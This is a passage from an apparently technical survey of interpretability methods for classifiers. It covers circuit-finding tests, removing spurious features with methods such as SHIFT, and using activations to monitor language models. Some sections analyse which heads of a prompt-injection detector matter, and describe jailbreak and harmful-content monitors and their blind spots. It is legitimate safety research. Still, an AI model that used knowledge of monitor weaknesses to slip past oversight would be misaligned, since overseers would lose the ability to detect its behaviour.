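The faithfulness and complement tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a computation has three sequential steps and the circuit contains only the second. Removing that step stops the whole computation, so the complement test gives 0, the ideal score, but the circuit does nothing on its own, so its faithfulness is also 0. If the network instead has two copies of a mechanism and the circuit contains one, faithfulness can be close to 1, but the complement test can also give nearly 1 because the other copy still works.

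Even a circuit that passes both tests may not make the same decisions as the network. In the biography classifier, let m(·) be the average score, with the sign flipped for professors so that higher is correct for both professions. The candidate circuit contains only medical vocabulary, and ablation sets a component to its average value, 0.5.

| Data | Full classifier | Medical vocabulary only | Female-associated wording only | Both ablated | Faithfulness | Complement test |
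|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse and male professor | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| All four people | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit has a faithfulness of 1 across the four people, although it leaves out female-associated wording, which the classifier weights twice as heavily as medical vocabulary. The wording helps the classifier with two people and hurts it equally with the other two, so its effects cancel out in the average. The circuit labels everyone correctly, while the classifier gets two people wrong. A faithfulness of 1 therefore means only that the circuit and the classifier have the same average score. Finding a spurious feature also requires comparing their outputs one input at a time, or measuring faithfulness on data where the feature predicts the label.

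### Nouns, verbs and a circuit small enough to read

Marks and colleagues tested their method on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a language model that in this task chooses between two verb forms. They used four sentence types, from simple openings such as "The parents" to ones with another noun between the subject and the verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like". The sentences came in pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. The researchers varied the threshold and measured faithfulness on new sentences.

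Averaged over the four types, fewer than 100 nodes in the SAE feature circuits accounted for most of the behaviour. Circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. In the complement test, ablating a few nodes of the feature circuits was enough to eliminate the behaviour, compared with hundreds of neurons in the neuron circuits.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the node counts exaggerate the advantage, because an SAE error counts as one node but is a whole list of numbers, while a neuron is a single number. When they removed the errors in the running total from the circuits, performance fell sharply and could no longer reach its former maximum. Removing only the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Some of what the small circuits explain therefore passes through nodes with no description. They also measured faithfulness only from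 the third layer up, because components in earlier layers tend to respond to particular words, and the new sentences contained different words.

For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", the researchers wanted to label every node by hand, so they set a high threshold that left a manageable 86. Some features in this circuit detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect where the inserted clause begins and ends, and the model uses them to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. The circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" shares over 85% of its features with this one, so the model seems to handle both constructions in much the same way.

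The 86-node circuit, which the researchers could describe in full, has a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning it reproduces about a fifth of the behaviour. This is consistent with the result for fewer than 100 nodes, which is an average over four sentence types. A lower threshold would raise the share but also the number of nodes to label. The circuit is still useful for suggesting which components to alter, since removing a few nodes can break a computation that needs many. It is a much weaker basis for explaining how the model chooses the verb.

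The labels also depend on who interprets the features. Raters gave the most influential features for this sentence type an average interpretability score of 62 out of 100, compared with 30 for the most influential neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues say this choice of raters certainly influenced the scores.

The researchers then applied the method to a classifier built on Pythia-70M and trained to distinguish biographies of male professors from those of female nurses. Many of the circuit's 67 features detected gendered pronouns or names, while a few responded to nursing or academic vocabulary.

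### Connections in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched two such models, ViT-B and OpenCLIP, for circuits made of edges. ViT-B was trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. OpenCLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with written labels.

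Their method, Vi-CD, treats attention heads and MLPs as nodes. The input to each node is a sum of the outputs of earlier nodes, so the researchers can replace one term in the sum and leave the others alone:

input to a node = clean outputs over the circuit's edges + corrupted outputs over all other edges

A head can thus supply information to one later component but not to another, a distinction that a list of important heads would miss.

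To find the circuit for zebras, the researchers would take 128 photographs of zebras that the model labels correctly and use software to make a copy of each with the zebra replaced by plausible background. Vi-CD goes through the edges one by one, replacing each edge's value from the original photograph with its value from the copy. If the score for "zebra" barely changes, Vi-CD deletes the edge and continues with the smaller circuit. To make this feasible, the researchers treated all heads in a layer as receiving the same input, which divided the number of edges by roughly the number of heads.

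For ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits reached almost perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. The best gradient-based method, which uses integrated gradients, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. The version that uses a single gradient did little better than deleting edges at random. Attribution patching had worked for most components of Pythia-70M, so its accuracy on one network doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. Vi-CD avoids the gradient approximation but has to patch every edge at least once, and Żukowska and colleagues identify the computation this takes as an obstacle to using it on the largest models.

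Here, unlike in the formula above, a circuit's faithfulness is the model's accuracy on photographs of the target class when only the circuit's edges carry information about the object. This does not test the zebra circuit on other animals, so it could label every horse a zebra without lowering its score. The researchers provide some evidence against this, since merging the circuits for two classes produced a circuit that could tell those classes apart without further training. The circuits also reflect similarity between classes. Those for two breeds of corgi share many more edges with each other than with the circuit for a revolver.

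With these image pairs, the method tends to miss spurious features in the background. The background is the same in both pictures, so edges that carry only background information show no difference and are left out of the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the circuit then focuses on the object. But if a classifier recognised cows partly by the grass around them, the cow circuit would tend to omit the grass. Detecting that reliance on grass would require pairs that show the same cow with different surroundings.

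As a causal check, the researchers tried to block typographic attacks, in which a word written on a picture makes OpenCLIP choose that word as the label. They reversed the usual arrangement, using the picture with the word as the clean input and the original as the corrupted one, and found circuits for 13 attack words. For each component in a circuit, they calculated the average direction v in which the added word shifts its output. They then removed some of that direction from the output h:

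new h = h − α × ReLU(c) × v

where c measures how strongly v is present in h, and α sets the strength of the change.

| Attack | Successful attacks | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

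Because the researchers chose α to cut successful attacks by about 90%, the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is more informative than the fall in attacks. Accuracy dropped by just over one percentage point for two of the attacks, but by seven points for the third. When the researchers changed the same number of edges outside the circuit, attacks became less successful only once the model's accuracy had deteriorated badly, which is good evidence that the circuits carry the effect of the written words.

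A second experiment shows why such controls matter. The researchers used circuits for three kinds of gun to make OpenCLIP less likely to match harmless pictures with captions containing inserted words about danger. The error rate fell from 11.7% to between 4.9% and 5.7%, but changing the same number of random edges also lowered it, to about 9%. Roughly two-fifths of the improvement therefore didn't depend on finding the right circuit. Repeated searches for the same class also returned circuits that only partly overlapped.

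### Several circuits for one photograph

Vi-CD finds the connections that produce a given label. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start instead from a photograph and look for the properties the classifier detects in it, whether or not they help determine the label. For a picture of a scoreboard, they found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, including ones for sky, flags and clocks.

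Each circuit begins with a neuron whose activity on the photograph is in the top 1% of its activity across all the pictures in the dataset. The researchers set this neuron to zero and measure how much the activity of each neuron in the next layer falls. A large fall indicates a strong dependence, but the two neurons may still represent unrelated things. The researchers also compare the pictures that activate each neuron most and count how many the two neurons share. They keep a connection only if it passes a threshold on both measures. They then repeat the procedure from the newly connected neurons until they find no new connections.

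To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues set every neuron in them to zero and measured the classifier's output score, averaged over 100 photographs. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons at random, and the same number from outside the circuits.

| Network | Original score | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons outside the circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
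| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly matter more than other neurons, although the difference is much smaller in MobileNetV3 than in the ResNets. Kwon and colleagues describe the first comparison as a test of faithfulness and the last as a test of completeness. But by the definitions above, removing the circuit and running the rest is the complement test. Removing an equal number of neurons from outside the circuit is a useful control, but it leaves most of the other neurons running, so it can't show that the circuit is sufficient.

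The results are mixed when treated as a complement test. In three transformer-based image models, the researchers measured accuracy instead of the score. Removing the circuits cut accuracy from 81.9% to 36.9% in one model and from 62.2% to 23.8% in another, while removing random neurons lowered it by at most 2.4 percentage points. In the third, ViT, accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 58.5%. ViT kept three-quarters of its accuracy without the circuits, so the circuits must have missed much of what the model uses. Loosening the first threshold to admit more neurons did not increase the damage in ResNet-50, which suggests that the threshold alone does not explain gaps of this kind.

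Some researchers draw circuits without removing any part of the network. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) first look for the smallest part of a picture that preserves the classifier's label. They pass this part through the network and keep the most active units in each layer. They calculate the strength of each connection by multiplying the size of its weights by the activity of the unit it comes from, and use gradients as additional information. For a photograph of a dog, about 5% of the pixels were enough to preserve the label, and the classifier's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53 when the rest was blank. This is evidence that those pixels matter, but for the units the procedure shows only where activity and weights are large, and other units can cancel the effects of a very active one.

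### Attention heads in a filter for malicious prompts

Classifiers that screen messages to chat systems often look for prompt injection, text written to make the system disregard its instructions. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) examined one such publicly available classifier, a 12-layer transformer based on DeBERTa. They used about 30,000 prompts, a third of which were attacks.

They gave each attention head an influence score on each prompt:

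influence = Δ × C × α

Δ is the head's direct contribution to the final score, positive if it favours "injection" and negative if it favours "benign". C is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and α is the layer's share of the total across layers. All three come from an ordinary run of the classifier, with no patching or gradients, so the method needs little enough compute to apply to every prompt.

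A few heads dominated, most of them in the last two layers. Head 6 in the last layer had the highest average influence towards "injection" on prompts that the classifier wrongly flagged, at 0.13, compared with 0.03 on attacks that it correctly caught. The same head could favour "benign" on other prompts. The concentration in late layers may partly reflect the method, since Δ leaves out the indirect effects of early heads. Bouger and colleagues also note that activations in earlier layers may represent information differently, so measuring them against the final score can be misleading.

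The model also seems to have more than one way of classifying a prompt as benign. Total influence had three peaks across correctly accepted prompts. One peak consisted mostly of long, structured prompts, another of medium-length instructions, and the third of short tasks such as translations. A circuit averaged over all benign prompts could obscure the differences between these groups.

The researchers then removed the six heads with the most influence on correctly detected attacks. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell by 0.014 to 0.898. It caught 257 fewer attacks out of roughly 10,000 but correctly accepted 50 more benign prompts. Part of the effect may therefore be a shift in the balance between the two labels, like the one caused by replacing g with a constant in the biography classifier.

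Among heads selected on attacks, removing the six chosen by Δ alone reduced F1 by 0.009, and removing the six chosen by their share of the activations reduced it by 0.007. Among heads selected on correctly accepted benign prompts, removing the six chosen by Δ alone reduced F1 by 0.015, compared with 0.009 for the six chosen by the combined score. Bouger and colleagues conclude that the combined score identifies the most decision-critical heads, but their results support this only for the heads selected on attacks. They also did not compare these losses with the loss from removing six random heads. They suspect that other heads compensate for the removed ones, which would explain why the classifier works almost as well without the heads that seemed to matter most.

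## Can changing a few components correct a classifier?

Developers usually deal with a spurious feature by retraining the classifier on data in which the feature no longer predicts the label, but sometimes they have no such data. For example, if all the X-rays of sick patients came from one hospital and all those of healthy patients from another, a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital, and more data from the same two hospitals would not correct it. Editing the network needs no new labels, but it requires knowing which components to change. Marks and colleagues tested this approach on their classifier of nurses and professors.

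### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a dataset that gives each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues drew two sets from it. The ambiguous set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The balanced set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The researchers trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M using only the ambiguous set and kept the balanced set for testing.

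Their correction method, SHIFT, starts from the classifier's circuit, which had 67 features. The researchers inspected each feature by looking at the passages of general text that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and ablated all 55. As an optional last step, they trained the edited classifier further on the ambiguous set.

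| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
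| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the output matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man". A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

Because the four groups are equal in size, the first two columns also show who gained and who lost:

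average accuracy on male professors and female nurses = profession accuracy + gender accuracy − 50%

average accuracy on female professors and male nurses = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 50%

The original classifier correctly classified 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% of the female professors and male nurses. SHIFT changed these figures to 92.5% and 84.5%. The classifier trained on balanced data scored 92.4% on the male professors and female nurses, almost the same as SHIFT. The original did better on them because it could use their gender, so a successful correction should lower accuracy on them by about seven points.

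Further training on the ambiguous set raised the two figures to 95.1% and 91.1%, even though that set contains the same spurious correlation that caused the problem. With the gender features gone, the classifier apparently had little left from which to relearn gender. Training may also have helped by resetting the threshold. In the four-person example, setting g to zero made the classifier label everyone a professor until the threshold changed.

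To check their judgements, Marks and colleagues also ablated the 55 features in the circuit that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set, a selection that uses information SHIFT does not have. Profession accuracy was the same as with SHIFT, so judging the features by eye worked about as well as choosing them with labels. SHIFT's apparent advantage on the worst group, 76.0% against 62.9%, is doubtful. By the formulas above, a group in that row can be as low as 62.9% only if another is above 100%, so either the groups were not quite equal or one of the figures is wrong.

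The researchers planned to apply SHIFT to neurons as well, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they used the balanced set to choose 55 neurons and replaced each neuron's activation with its average. This closed less than half of the gap in profession accuracy between the original classifier and the one trained on balanced data. The result supports using SAE features, but the comparison favours them because it used equal numbers of neurons and features. Neuron circuits in this model tend to need far more components than feature circuits, so 55 neurons may be too few.

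The other baseline, the concept bottleneck, also works without balanced data. It measures how closely the language model's representation of a text matches each concept in a list, and trains a classifier on those measurements alone. It reached 83.3%, about five points below SHIFT.

SHIFT does not require anyone to know the spurious feature in advance, but in this experiment the judges did know it, because they had created the bias. Gender is also easy to recognise in a feature that responds to "she" or to women's first names. A classifier that relied on the style of one website, for example, might use features that look harmless or that nobody can interpret. The method also needs SAEs for the model, which take a lot of compute to train, and it cannot remove what they miss. Here the SAE errors made up between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. The model was small, and the task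 involved only two professions.

### Retraining the last layer or erasing a direction

Two common, simpler remedies are last-layer retraining, which refits only the network's final weights, and concept erasure, which finds and removes the direction in the activations that carries an unwanted property. Marks and colleagues note that both require labelled data in which the spurious feature does not always match the correct label.

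For example, if developers can refit the four-person classifier's weights on all four people, they can find score = m − 0.5, which labels everyone correctly. But if they have only the female nurse and the male professor, 2m − 1, 2g − 1 and m + g − 1 all fit equally well, so the data don't favour 2m − 1, the only one of the three that ignores g.

Concept erasure fails in a different way. Its simplest version subtracts men's average activations from women's and removes the resulting direction. Across all four people, the women's average is m = 0.5 and g = 1, and the men's is m = 0.5 and g = 0, so erasing the difference removes g and leaves m intact. But with only the female nurse and the male professor, the averages differ equally in m and g. Erasing that direction leaves the two people with identical activations, so the classifier loses profession along with gender. Developers could find the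 gender direction in other labelled text, but only if they knew that gender was the problem.

The bottom row of the table shows a linear classifier trained on labelled balanced data, which gives an idea of what retraining can achieve. It scored 93.0%, almost the same as SHIFT with further training. When balanced data are available, retraining is the better choice because it needs no SAE and no inspection of features. SHIFT's advantage is that it reached about the same accuracy without any labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. The comparison did not include concept erasure with a gender direction taken from other text, which would have been a stronger competitor than neurons.

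### SHIFT as a benchmark

Later researchers mostly used SHIFT to grade SAEs rather than to repair classifiers. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated it in two ways. In one, a language model replaces the human judge. In the other, a probe learns to predict the spurious label, and the features that contribute most to the probe are the ones to ablate. The probe makes the test cheap and repeatable, but it needs labels for the spurious property, so it no longer tests whether anyone could find an unknown problem. The score is

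score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a probe trained on the intended label − accuracy before)

A score of 1 means the edit recovers all the accuracy lost to the spurious feature, and 0 means it recovers none. With the classifier trained on balanced data as the upper limit, the original SHIFT result scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. Further training raises the score to 1.00, while editing the 55 neurons gives 0.44.

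Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included this test in *SAEBench*, a larger set of benchmarks, as Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). They applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. According to *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, its two datasets are Bias in Bios and Amazon reviews. In Bias in Bios, the intended label is profession and the spurious one is gender. In the Amazon reviews, the intended label is product category and the spurious one is whether the review is positive.

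SCR sets features to zero because that is a stricter test than pushing them to extreme values. Suppose four features each add 0.5 to the score for "nurse" whenever a biography contains female-associated wording. Setting one to zero leaves 1.5 of the effect. Setting it to −3 times its usual strength cancels the whole effect, even though the other three are still active and the researcher may not know they exist. Zeroing removes the whole effect only if the researcher has found all the features that contribute to it.

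When Karvonen and colleagues ablated a fixed number of features, scores fell for most SAE designs as the SAEs grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000. They suspected feature splitting. If a large SAE has separate features for pronouns, first names and words like "mother", ablating 20 features removes less of the information about gender. The decline persisted when they varied the number of features they ablated, which suggests that it didn't happen only because 20 features are a smaller share of a larger SAE.

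Matryoshka SAEs were the exception and generally improved as they got larger. They learn features at several levels of detail at once, which keeps broad features from splitting into narrower ones. But their advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because small models represent concepts such as professions less clearly. The model in the SHIFT experiment is less than half the size of Pythia-160M.

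Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SCR five times on a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with a different random seed each time. The average score was 0.174 with ten features ablated and 0.351 with 500. Both are far below SHIFT's 0.86, but the tests differ in several ways. SCR uses a probe to select features from a single layer, while SHIFT edited features at many points in the network after a person had checked them.

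Chanin also found problems with the SCR score itself. One test used artificial activations built as sums of known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and added a perfect one, which contained the true features and always gave them their true strengths. With ten features ablated, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

The four-person classifier suggests how this could happen. Removing g completely leaves two of the four labels right. An inaccurate SAE that removed only half of g would leave a score of m + g − 1.5, which is 0.5 for the female nurse, −0.5 for the male nurse and the female professor, and −1.5 for the male professor. Three of the four labels are then right. The worse edit gives higher accuracy because it happens to suit the old threshold. SHIFT avoids this problem through further training, which SCR doesn't include.

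Ablating more features made the ranking even worse. With ten features ablated, SAEs whose directions were closer to the true ones tended to get higher SCR scores (rank correlation 0.65). With 500, they tended to get lower scores (−0.64). On Gemma-2-2B, SCR scores with 500 features also fell as SAEs received more training. Chanin recommends against using the benchmark at all. Low SCR scores are therefore poor evidence that SHIFT fails on larger models, and high scores are poor evidence that a particular SAE would make it work. Answering the question will require more experiments like the original one, with real classifiers and a person choosing the features.

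Results from other tasks are a reason to try simple methods first. Karvonen and colleagues note that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of their benchmarks. Chanin cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that probes built on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression when data were scarce, labels were wrong or the inputs changed. Chanin also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that changing SAE features controlled a language model less well than prompting it or using a direction calculated from a difference in averages. None of these comparisons involved removing a spurious feature from a classifier.

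### Backgrounds in photographs

Marks and colleagues credit the idea behind SHIFT to work on image models by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, who interpreted individual attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and ablated the undesired ones. An attention head is a coarse unit to remove because it may do several things. More recent work on image classifiers has moved to smaller features, as in language models.

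In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) used cross-layer transcoders to look for spurious features in vision transformers and remove them. They used the transcoder's weights to calculate how strongly each feature promotes each later one, and multiplied the result by how often the two are active together. To check this measure, they ablated the ten features with the highest values for each of 50 classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while ablating random features did not reduce it. In DINO, a model trained without labels, accuracy fell less, from 76% to 62%.

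They then looked for features that strongly promote a class but are rarely active in pictures of it. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, they found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had identified as spurious. The search doesn't require a list of suspected spurious features, which is an advantage over choosing pairs of pictures by hand.

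However, the method will miss many spurious features, because it accepts a feature as a legitimate cause if the feature promotes a class and often appears with that class. If most photographs of cows show grass, a cow classifier's reliance on grass would pass as legitimate. To limit this, Chen and colleagues combined pictures from three collections, but this helps only if the collections have different backgrounds. The method could also flag legitimate features that are uncommon, such as an unusual view of the object. With only two published examples, it is hard to say how often either mistake occurs.

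The removal experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset in which landbirds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water. The researchers trained a linear classifier on CLIP's final activations, then found one circuit for training pictures with land backgrounds and another for those with water backgrounds. They assumed that features in both circuits identify the bird, while features in only one reflect the background. They set the background features to their average values.

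| Edit | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |
| SAE features | 99% | 53% |
| Features from a BatchTopK SAE | 97% | 56% |
| SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| Transcoder features | 95% | 71% |

SpLiCE describes CLIP's final activations in terms of named concepts, and a person removes those related to land, such as "bamboo" and "forest". The transcoder edit raised accuracy on waterbirds on land by 23 percentage points, 11 more than SpLiCE, but lowered accuracy on landbirds on land by three points. It also chose its features automatically, although it needed background labels for the training pictures, which SHIFT did not.

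Ablating random features made the classifier call almost everything on land a landbird, so ablation can shift the balance between the labels even when it has nothing to do with the background. The transcoder edit might partly have shifted the balance the other way, since a general push towards "waterbird" would also improve accuracy for waterbirds on land and slightly reduce it for landbirds on land. These two columns are not enough to rule this out.

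Testing landbirds on water would show whether the edit removed the influence of the background or only made the classifier predict "waterbird" more often. Accuracy on them should rise in the first case and fall in the second. Chen and colleagues followed the SpLiCE study in reporting only the two groups on land, so the improvement is promising but could be smaller than it looks. They also did not compare their edit with retraining the linear classifier on a balanced selection of pictures, which would have been easy because the classifier is only one layer and the background labels were already available.

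### Changing what a piece of a weight matrix writes

The edits described so far switch components off or weaken them while the network runs. Parameter decomposition also lets developers change the weights themselves. They can replace u, the output direction of a rank-one piece uvᵀ, so that the piece responds to the same inputs with a different output. The experiments with this kind of edit used text-generating language models, not classifiers.

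Bushnaq and colleagues tried it on the four-layer model they had decomposed with VPD. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that ":" would be followed by "o" where it might otherwise have been followed by ")". A simple rule about colons would not work, because most colons are not the start of an emoticon. In one matrix of the third layer, however, they found six pieces that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They edited one of them:

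W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ

Here ô is a direction of length 1 associated with the prediction "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula replaces the old piece, uvᵀ, with −αôvᵀ. The minus sign is needed because the piece's measurement, v·x, is negative on emoticons. If v·x is −2 and α is 3, the new piece adds 6ô, which makes "o" more likely.

The edit worked as intended, but it also changed other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues measured these side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on text in general. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to a weight matrix. They trained LoRA to predict "o" in the right places and to keep predictions on the surrounding tokens unchanged. With only ten training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off than the hand edit near emoticons, but a worse one on text in general. With 947 examples,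 LoRA had a better trade-off on both.

The comparison somewhat favors LoRA, because the researchers found its training examples by looking for places where the emoticon piece mattered. Without the decomposition, they would have needed another way to find emoticons. The comparison also favors the hand edit, because the researchers measured success only where the edited piece was active. An emoticon that the model handles through one of the other five pieces would not count as a failure.

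Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces. They also tried only one way of choosing the new direction. A later layer still processes the piece's output, and they suspect that a direction chosen to disturb that layer less would have fewer side effects. For now, the result suggests that hand edits are most useful when labelled examples are scarce, which is also when SHIFT has an advantage.

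Vigouroux and Sharkey made more precise edits using targeted decomposition. Their model had 12 layers and 85 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to activations. It had memorised two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", which load software libraries under short names. They decomposed only the computation that completes these lines and found 248 pieces, about five per matrix. Some pieces mattered only for "np", some only for "pd", and some for both.

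Ablating the pieces specific to one line completely suppressed the model's completion of that line and changed its predictions on general text by a KL divergence below 0.01. For scale, changing the probability of one of two outcomes from 50% to 43% produces a divergence of about 0.01.

They also ran an ordinary decomposition on the two lines alone, without the second stream of general text. Its pieces reproduced both completions correctly, so checking them only on those lines would have revealed no problem, but ablating any of them caused heavy damage elsewhere. This directly supports their warning about decompositions trained only on narrow data.

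Rewiring is a harder test than removal, because the training procedure rewards pieces that researchers can safely ablate but does nothing to make their outputs interchangeable. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked two pairs of pieces, one pair in an attention matrix and the other in an MLP matrix of the same layer. Each pair had one piece specific to "np" and one specific to "pd". They swapped the directions that the two pieces write, but not the directions they read. They also rescaled the swapped directions, since the two pieces may respond with different strengths. For example, if the "np" piece measures 4 along the direction it reads and the "pd" piece measures 2 along its own, then the "np" piece has to write the "pd" piece's direction at half its original size to have the same effect.

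The edited models completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", including in ordinary code. Predictions of "np" and "pd" in unrelated places changed little, which suggests that the edit changed the two memorised associations rather than the models' general tendency to produce those tokens. The researchers tried the swap on only these two pairs, so they did not pick the best result from many attempts.

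Some abilities are harder to separate from others. In the four-layer model, ablating all the pieces found for writing CSS could not remove that ability, because the model uses many of the same pieces for other text. Some individual pieces were specific to CSS, however. One was active on the spaces that indent lines of CSS, but not on those that indent Python. Ablating such a piece made predictions worse on CSS and did not change predictions on other languages.

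Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised sequences are relatively easy to edit. A spurious feature in a profession classifier is more like the ability to write CSS, since many words can indicate that a person is a woman, and some of the components that process them may also help to identify the profession. Even the swap's side effects might be too large for a classifier. The divergence was below 0.1 on most tokens of general text, but changing a probability from 50% to 29% produces a divergence of about 0.1. A change of that size may go unnoticed in generated text, but it would be enough to flip a borderline decision in a classifier that chooses whichever label has a probability above 50%.

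## Can a few components serve as a monitor?

A monitor doesn't change the classifier's output, so a badly chosen component can't damage the classifier as it could in an edit. But the monitor may miss what it should catch, or raise so many alarms that nobody acts on them. Most of the evidence comes from monitors that check text-generating language models for dangerous requests, deception or cheating. These monitors are also classifiers, and they take the language model's activations as input.

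### Four designs

Barez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of monitor by what each one reads.

| Design | What it reads | What developers need beforehand | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a layer | All the activations of a layer | Labelled examples of the problem | Very little, since the network computes the activations anyway |
| Alarm on named features | A few SAE features | An SAE and a list of the features that matter | Training the SAE and interpreting its features |
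| Circuit tracking | Features and their effects on one another | SAEs or transcoders, and an idea of what a bad circuit looks like | Tracing a new circuit for every token or step |
| Anomaly detection | Activations, compared with normal ones | A record of normal use | Checking many harmless oddities |

The four-person biography classifier is a convenient test case. Its score is m + 2g − 1.5, where m is medical vocabulary and g is female-associated wording. It mislabels the male nurse (m = 1, g = 0) and the female professor (m = 0, g = 1), so a good monitor would flag those two people and not the other two.

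A linear probe adds up activations with fixed weights and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. No linear probe can find this classifier's mistakes from m and g. With any weights, the totals for the two mislabelled people have the same sum as the totals for the other two, so the mislabelled people can't both be above the threshold while the others are both below it. Adding a product term solves this, because m + g − 2mg is 1 for both mistakes and 0 for both correct labels. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), which Barez and colleagues cite for this design, adds such terms to linear probes. The monitor can evaluate more terms when an input is difficult or when its operators have the resources for a more thorough check. In a large network, a layer often has a separate direction for the property of interest, and then a linear probe may be enough.

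Probes take little computation to run. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used them to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). Linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with virtually no extra computation. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta, to recognise conversations in which a wrong answer could cause real harm (*Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*). Their probes used about a millionth of the computation of comparable language-model monitors.

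An alarm on named features can be a written rule, such as "sound when m and g differ". The survey's example is *NExT-Guard* (2026), which checks a language model's answers for harmful content token by token. In one variant, a small classifier uses the strengths of selected SAE features to estimate the probability that the text is safe. This variant performed about as well as the main version, which needs no training. Its designers suspect that the classifier did no better because it judges each token in isolation.

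Circuit tracking also checks how the components affect the output. In the biography classifier, a circuit monitor could recompute the score with g set to its average, 0.5, and raise an alarm if the label changes. It would flag only the two mistakes. It would not flag the female nurse, because the female-associated wording in her biography does not change her label.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), which the survey cites for this design, applies it to language models that write out their reasoning in steps. The method puts transcoders into the model and traces the strongest influences backwards from the output of each step, through the active features, to the input tokens, which produces a graph with a weight on every connection. Barez and colleagues imagine a second model that inspects such graphs in real time. It would pause the output and call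 for human review if, for example, features for explosives activated features for a particular chemical. This would take a lot of computation. They note that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and the monitor would also have to trace a new graph at every token.

Anomaly detection needs no examples of the problem. Developers record activations during normal use, and the monitor flags whatever departs from them. The survey cites a 2026 study by Chaudhary and Barez that does this for harmful text. If the biography classifier's normal inputs are female nurses and male professors, the record contains only the points (1, 1) and (0, 0). The male nurse and the female professor are each 1 unit from the nearest recorded point, so the monitor flags both, even if nobody knows what m and g mean. But a monitor that measured distance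 from the record's average, (0.5, 0.5), could not distinguish the four people, because they are all equally far from it.

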